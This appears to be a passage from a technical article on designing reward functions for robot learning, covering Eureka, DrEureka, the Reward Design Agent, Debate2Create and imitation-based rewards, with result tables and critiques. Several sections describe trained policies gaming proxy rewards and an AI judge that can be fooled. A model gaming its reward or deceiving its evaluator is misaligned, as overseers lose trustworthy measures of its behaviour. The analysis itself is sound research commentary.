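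The coefficient doesn't need many examples. Scores from 12 ranked trajectories agreed closely with scores from 1,200, although the environment was very small and the 12 showed deliberately varied behaviour. Potential-based shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged if the compared trajectories start from the same distribution of states. A designer can therefore compute the coefficient with and without a shaping term, and if the two values differ, the term has altered the ranking.

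Full agreement doesn't rule out the bootstrap problem, so the coefficient can replace some of the training runs that check which behavior a reward encourages, but not those that check whether the robot can learn from it.

Tuning the Lunar Lander weights by hand was slow even with the coefficient, so Muslimani and colleagues also let a program choose them. Their method, Soft-TAC, scores each comparison with

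y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, α controls how sharply the score responds to their difference, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The usual method, cross-entropy, keeps adjusting the weights strongly for any comparison the reward gets badly wrong. The tanh curve is nearly flat there, so a few mistaken answers have little influence. The drawback is that a correct answer the reward gets badly wrong has little influence too.

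With 148 comparisons, policies trained on the learned Lunar Lander rewards landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for cross-entropy. This difference could easily be chance. Policies trained on the reward supplied with Lunar Lander landed on the pad every time. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, policies trained on the learned reward scored about 1,011 points, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward.

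The method did better in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where it adjusted only the reward's weight on progress. Its average lap time was 270.7 seconds, compared with 276.0 for the default reward and 277.7 for cross-entropy. The preferences came from recorded lap times rather than human judges, which made the test cleaner.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start a step earlier, with a task described in ordinary language. They turn the description into basic objectives and measurable outcomes, select a small set of outcomes as reward terms, and then fit the weights to a person's comparisons of trajectories.

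When the reward is a weighted sum, each answer about which behaviour a person prefers rules out some weights. Suppose someone prefers a robot that walks 6 metres without falling to one that walks 8 metres and falls once. The penalty for a fall must then be greater than the reward for 2 metres of progress. If the same person would accept one fall to walk 12 metres instead of 6, the penalty must be less than the reward for 6 metres. The next question can test a penalty equal to about 4 metres. Shi and Knox keep only weights that fit every answer, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms. This is far more direct than training a robot with each set of weights, but it works only if the chosen terms can express what the person wants and the answers are consistent.

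Agreement scores can also filter rewards written by a program. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model proposes a batch of reward functions, and the system trains policies only for those that agree best with the preferences collected so far. The first round has no stored preferences, so the filter can't help until some policies have been trained and compared. A vision-language model makes those comparisons, and if it picks the worse driving, the filter will favour rewards that make the same mistake.

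## Letting a language model or recorded examples supply the function

The Gran Turismo system uses a language model to write rewards. A language model can also revise them, which experts usually do by trial and error, if a program gives it the results of each round of training. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole loop this way, and most later systems build on its method. A designer can also replace written reward terms with examples, either recordings of the movement or people's choices between clips.

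### The Eureka loop

Eureka uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A round has five steps:

1. The program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot's state, without any existing reward code.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one.
4. The program scores the policies by the task metric and keeps the best reward.
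5. It sends that reward back to GPT-4, with a record of how the metric and each reward term changed during training, and asks for 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues did five runs of five rounds each, so they trained up to 400 policies before the final evaluation.

Some of the generated programs don't run, which is one reason to generate 16 at once. If each had a 50% chance of failing, all 16 would fail about once in 65,000 rounds. In the experiments, at least one of the first 16 always ran.

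The training record gives GPT-4 more information than the final score does. If a reward term stays at 0.98 throughout training, for example, the policy has almost no room to improve it, so GPT-4 can rescale or remove the term. When Ma and colleagues sent GPT-4 only the task metric, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Two rounds of 16 rewards, with feedback between them, also gave better results than 32 rewards written at once.

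Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Twenty of the tasks used a pair of five-fingered hands, for instance to throw an object from one hand to the other. They report that Eureka outperformed the benchmarks' own rewards, which reinforcement learning researchers had written, on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent.

The first figure appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks and on all nine of the others, which makes 24 out of 29, or 83 per cent.

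The average improvement comes from a score for each task:

(E − S) / |H − S|

E is the task metric's value after training with Eureka's reward, H its value with the human-written reward, and S its value with the metric itself as the reward. A reward that performs as well as the human-written one normally scores 1. A few tasks had extreme scores, so Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. If Eureka had scored 1 on 21 tasks and 3 on the other eight, the average improvement would have been 55 per cent, so the published average could come mostly from large gains on a minority of tasks.

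The loop alone was not enough for harder skills. To get a simulated hand to spin a pen, Ma and colleagues first trained it to turn the pen to random orientations, then on the sequence of positions in a spin. Policies trained on only one of these stages never completed a full cycle.

### Transfer to a physical robot

In *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), policies trained with Eureka's rewards covered no distance on a real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. Overexerting the motors often raises the score in simulation, so a search that selects by that score tends to discard reward functions that penalize effort.

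DrEureka makes two changes. The prompt tells GPT-4 to include reward terms for safety and smooth movement. Then the program tests the resulting policy while varying the simulator's physical parameters one at a time, to find, for example, the range of friction in which the robot can still walk. GPT-4 uses these ranges to propose 16 configurations, each specifying which parameters to randomise and by how much, and the program trains policies with each.

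The table shows results on a 5-metre track, with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

| Training set-up | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward and randomisation | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 versions | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best version | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka, without the measured ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

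The third row suggests that the safety instruction accounted for most of the difference, because neither the version in that row nor Eureka used randomisation. GPT-4 needed more than general knowledge of physics to choose the randomisation. Without the measured ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that Ma and colleagues scored them as zero.

The average of the 16 versions is the fairer figure to compare with the human-written set-up, because Ma and colleagues could identify the best version only by testing all 16 on the robot. Even this comparison somewhat favours DrEureka, because the test used only the speed for which its policies were trained, while the human-written set-up trained one policy to follow a range of speeds. Ma and colleagues put little weight on the ranking. They aimed to show that the method can produce a usable set-up.

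On a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. Policies from the human-written set-up turned it 3.24 radians (about half a turn), and DrEureka's policies turned it 4.67 radians on average and 9.39 at best. However, DrEureka's policies held the cube for only about 16 seconds on average, while those from the human-written set-up never dropped it.

They also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no existing reward. It stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person for safety, and for more than four minutes in an outdoor run. The simulator could not model the ball's soft, bouncy surface accurately, so the policy had to cope with a large reality gap.

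### Finding failures in video

A training record can show that a box reached its target without showing how it got there. Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent to check the movement as well. It uses GPT-5, which can take in images, and works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits a written instruction into about 5 to 10 subtasks and writes several rewards, each a weighted sum with terms for the subtasks.
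2. The program trains a policy with each reward and records three episodes.
3. GPT-5 looks at images from each episode, gives each subtask a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and describes what went wrong.
4. The program keeps the reward with the highest average mark.
5. GPT-5 rewrites a subtask if its wording allowed the wrong behaviour, then revises the reward.

In one test, a simulated humanoid had to walk behind a package and push it to a target. Early in the search it succeeded every time, but by leaning its torso on the package. GPT-5 gave a low score to the subtask for placing both hands on the package and rewrote it to require continuous contact with both hands. It also multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the reward is multiplied by 0.1 rather than by the average of 0.5, so the robot loses most of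 the reward if it pushes with one hand.

The revised term is still a proxy, because the published code calculates "contact" mainly from the hand's distance to the centre of the box's rear face. A hand hovering 10 centimetres behind that point scores higher (about 0.60) than a hand touching the face 20 centimetres to one side of it (about 0.36). Checking the simulator's contact forces would avoid this mistake, if the reward code had access to them.

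Lee and colleagues compared the agent with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own rewards on 12 table-top tasks for a robot arm and 4 tasks for a humanoid. Eureka also ran on GPT-5, with the same amount of training. They measured success with each benchmark's own test, and alignment with a score of up to 1 for how well videos of the robot matched the instruction.

| Reward | Arm: success | Arm: alignment | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: alignment |
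|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Human-written | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The two automated methods did about equally well on the arm tasks, although only the Reward Design Agent learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often but followed the instructions less closely. For example, its humanoid threw the package to the target.

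Image analysis was the most important part of the method in an experiment on the charger and package tasks. Adding it to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment.

The alignment marks come from GPT-4.1, not people. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that wrote the rewards, but both are OpenAI models and may still make some of the same mistakes. The scale is also unclear. The paper describes dividing a mark from 1 to 5 by 5, so the lowest possible score is 0.2, yet it reports an alignment of 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

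Splitting a task can cause its own problems. When the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into a basket, the rewards for catching discouraged it from trying to throw, much as the brick-stacking arm kept hold of its brick.

### Changing the body and the reward together

A reward that works for one robot body may work badly for another, so *Debate2Create* (2026) searches for the body and the reward together. It uses several copies of GPT-5.2 with different instructions. One proposes changes to the body, such as longer legs. Another criticises the proposals and, after the first has revised them, writes rewards for the new bodies. The program trains 16 combinations of body and reward in each of five rounds. Four more copies comment on the best result's speed, stability, energy use and novelty, and their comments guide the next round.

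These comments don't decide which combination wins. The program selects by a fixed score, the robot's distance from its starting point added up over every time step:

S = d₀ + d₁ + … + d_{T−1}

The experiments used five standard simulated robots. The table gives each score as a multiple of the score with the original body and reward, calculated from the published averages.

| Robot | New reward only | New body only | Both |
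|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1.17 | 2.87 | 3.16 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, moves in a plane) | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1.29 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| Swimmer (a chain of segments) | 0.98 | 10.13 | 9.33 |
| Walker2D (two legs, moves in a plane) | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.36 |

The largest gains came from the new bodies, so they are weak evidence of whether a language model writes good rewards. With the original bodies, the new rewards changed the score by between −2 and +29 per cent.

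The Hopper results best support searching for a robot's body and reward together. Hopper's new body did worse than the original with the old reward, so a search that changed only the body would have rejected it. The same body did 50 per cent better than the original set-up when combined with the new reward. For four of the five robots, changing both gave a larger gain than the sum of the gains from changing each alone. But with five training runs per combination, this extra gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs only for Hopper.

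Feedback between rounds helped here too, as the full method scored 18 to 35 per cent higher than generating 80 combinations without feedback. All of these results are from simulation, and a search that can change the body has more ways to exploit errors in the simulated physics. A good score therefore doesn't show that anyone could build the robot or that a real one would walk.

### Who supplies the task metric

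All these systems depend on a person to define success. Eureka measures success with a function supplied with the benchmark. For one two-handed task, the function gives a full point if both blocks are near their goals, half a point if only the left one is, and nothing if only the right one is. Another task is to put a block in a bucket, but its function checks only that the block is within a set distance of the bucket. Eureka treats such functions as correct and searches for rewards that score well on them.

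Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not match what people want, as one of their own experiments shows. The metric for a simulated humanoid was its forward speed. They replaced the automatic training record with a person's written comments on how the robot ran, then showed videos of the resulting policy and the best ordinary Eureka policy to 20 students not involved in the research. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments. It ran somewhat slower but had a safer, more stable gait, which the speed metric didn't measure.

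A longer search makes a faulty metric more dangerous. Suppose each generated reward independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a policy that gets the highest score by behaving unacceptably. A person who tries four rewards has about a 19 per cent chance of finding such a policy. A program that tries 80 has about a 98 per cent chance, and it will select such a policy if it finds one. The person might also notice the problem while watching the robot, which a program that receives only numerical scores can't do.

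The Reward Design Agent reduces this risk by examining images, but a person still writes the instruction, and the benchmark's code still contains a test of success. The agent also selects rewards by GPT-5's scores, so it can choose one that consistently fools GPT-5. In earlier experiments, vision-language judges made this kind of error, including rewarding an arm for fitting a nut it had only picked up.

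By contrast, *Debate2Create* argues that language models should not define the metric for success, so that a design cannot beat a better robot through a persuasive explanation. The paper acknowledges that a fixed metric reduces specification gaming but does not eliminate it. Its metric measures distance, so a robot that tumbles a long way can outscore one that walks a shorter distance.

Language models can therefore do much of the work of writing and weighting shaping terms, but the designer still has to decide what counts as success and check that the metric measures it.

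### Were the human-written rewards good enough?

How Eureka's rewards compare with human-written ones depends on how much effort went into the latter. The Eureka experiments partly favoured the human-written rewards, because they used learning settings that other researchers had tuned to make those rewards work. But Eureka could choose among hundreds of rewards using the same metric that later ranked the two methods, while the benchmark's designers may have stopped once the robot could do the task.

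A fairer test would give a human expert the same metric and the same number of training runs as the language model. It would be easier to let an ordinary optimiser adjust the weights in the human-written reward. If that closed most of the gap between the two rewards, the advantage would come mostly from extra search rather than from the language model's contribution.

Ma and colleagues found that, on the tasks they tried, starting Eureka from a human-written reward gave better results than either that reward alone or an ordinary Eureka run, which starts from nothing. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. The result also suggests giving such a system the designer's best attempt as a starting point.

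Another problem with the humanoid comparison by Lee and colleagues is that the benchmark had no written instructions, so they wrote their own from the official task definitions. The human-written rewards therefore lost alignment marks for not matching wording that their designers had never seen. The 0.08 success rate of these rewards isn't affected, but it was measured with a learning algorithm that Lee and colleagues chose, and a reward tuned with one algorithm can do badly with another.

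These experiments also provide a partial check on Eureka. With a newer language model, another simulator and a different learning algorithm, Eureka still succeeded more often than the human-written rewards. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to exaggerate its success. *Debate2Create* also used Eureka as a baseline and reports that its own method scored higher on all five robots. However, its method could change the robot's body and Eureka couldn't, so the comparison doesn't show which system writes better rewards.

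Each new reward requires another round of training, which takes up most of the computing time. The computing times in the table are only roughly comparable because they leave out the final retraining and come from different graphics cards.

| System | Policies trained in one search | Computation for one search |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 80 | Less than a day on 8 graphics cards |
| Reward Design Agent, arm | 20 | 20–40 card-hours |
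| Reward Design Agent, humanoid | 40 | 240–360 card-hours |
| Debate2Create | 80 | About 40 card-hours |

Trying fewer rewards per round saves money but can greatly lower the success rate. On the charger and package tasks, the Reward Design Agent's success rate was 0.20 with one reward per round, 0.51 with two and 1.0 with eight. For a robot that takes three and a half hours to train, a search of 80 policies would take nearly 12 days on one graphics card. Quick checks before training, such as comparing how each reward ranks a few saved trajectories, are therefore especially useful when training is this slow.

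### Tracking recorded motion

A designer who can't describe a natural walk in a formula may be able to record one. The reward then compares the robot with the recording at every step:

r = exp(−‖q − q*‖²/σ²)

Here q is the list of the robot's joint angles, q* is the corresponding list from the recording at that moment, and σ is the tolerance. This reward has the same form as the usual one for matching a commanded speed, except that the target changes throughout the movement.

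Tracking recordings let OmniRetarget use only five reward terms, but much of the design work moves from the reward to preparing the recordings.

A person and a robot have different proportions, so the designer has to convert the recorded movement before the robot can imitate it. Suppose the person is twice the robot's height and carries a box 40 centimetres wide. If the program halves all the distances in the recording, the target positions for the robot's hands will be 20 centimetres apart, inside the box. No policy can match that target, and a robot that tries to may crush or drop the box. The designer has to preserve the contact between the hands and the box, even if this changes the pose.

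The designer also has to decide which errors matter. If each of 29 joints is off by 0.1 radians, the sum of the squared errors is 0.29. A single wrist off by 0.54 radians, or 31 degrees, gives the same total. With σ = 0.5, both poses score 0.31, but the first error would hardly be noticeable and the second could make the robot drop the box. Giving the wrists a higher weight or adding a term for the object's position can make the second pose score lower than the first.

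A recording also specifies when the robot should make each movement. If a push delays the robot by half a second, the robot earns more reward by catching up, even if the safest response is to pause. The designer has to choose when to end the episode and how far the robot may depart from the recording.

Other methods score the general style of the movement without requiring a particular pose at each moment. A neural network learns to distinguish recorded movements from the robot's, and the policy earns reward when the network fails to do so. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers first used this comparison as the whole objective, while some later work adds it to other rewards as shaping. The comparison doesn't reward the robot for going where its operator wants, so the designer still has to write a reward for the task.

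An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that explains the recorded behaviour. It assumes that the person in the recording performed the task nearly as well as possible. If the person always walked around a rug, the algorithm can't determine from the path alone whether the rug was slippery, valuable or out of the way. Those explanations would call for different behaviour in another room.

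### Learning from comparisons

Learning a reward from people's choices between clips suits tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as the one-legged robot's backflip.

Each choice between two clips gives little information. Suppose someone prefers a slow robot with relaxed arms to a fast one with stiff arms. The choice doesn't show whether speed or posture mattered, so the network may learn to reward slowness. A clip of a fast robot with relaxed arms would help separate the two explanations. The designer therefore has to choose clips that vary the important features separately, or use a program that looks for informative pairs.

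MAPL, which learns walking rewards this way, still used potential-based shaping, so comparisons don't remove the need to help the search along.

Lee and colleagues argue that comparisons made by vision-language models are often too sparse to teach fine control. They also argue that large learned reward models require a lot of computation to run in fast simulators and are difficult to correct when the robot misbehaves. Training 4,096 simulated robots for one 16-second episode, at 100 decisions a second, requires more than 6.5 million reward calculations. A short program can do these quickly, and a designer can read it to find the faulty term.

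The designer must also choose who compares the clips, what question they answer and what they can see, so that they can tell whether a gripper is holding its object or only appears to be. The clips don't show the load on the motors, so a designer who wants to limit wear still has to write a penalty for torque.
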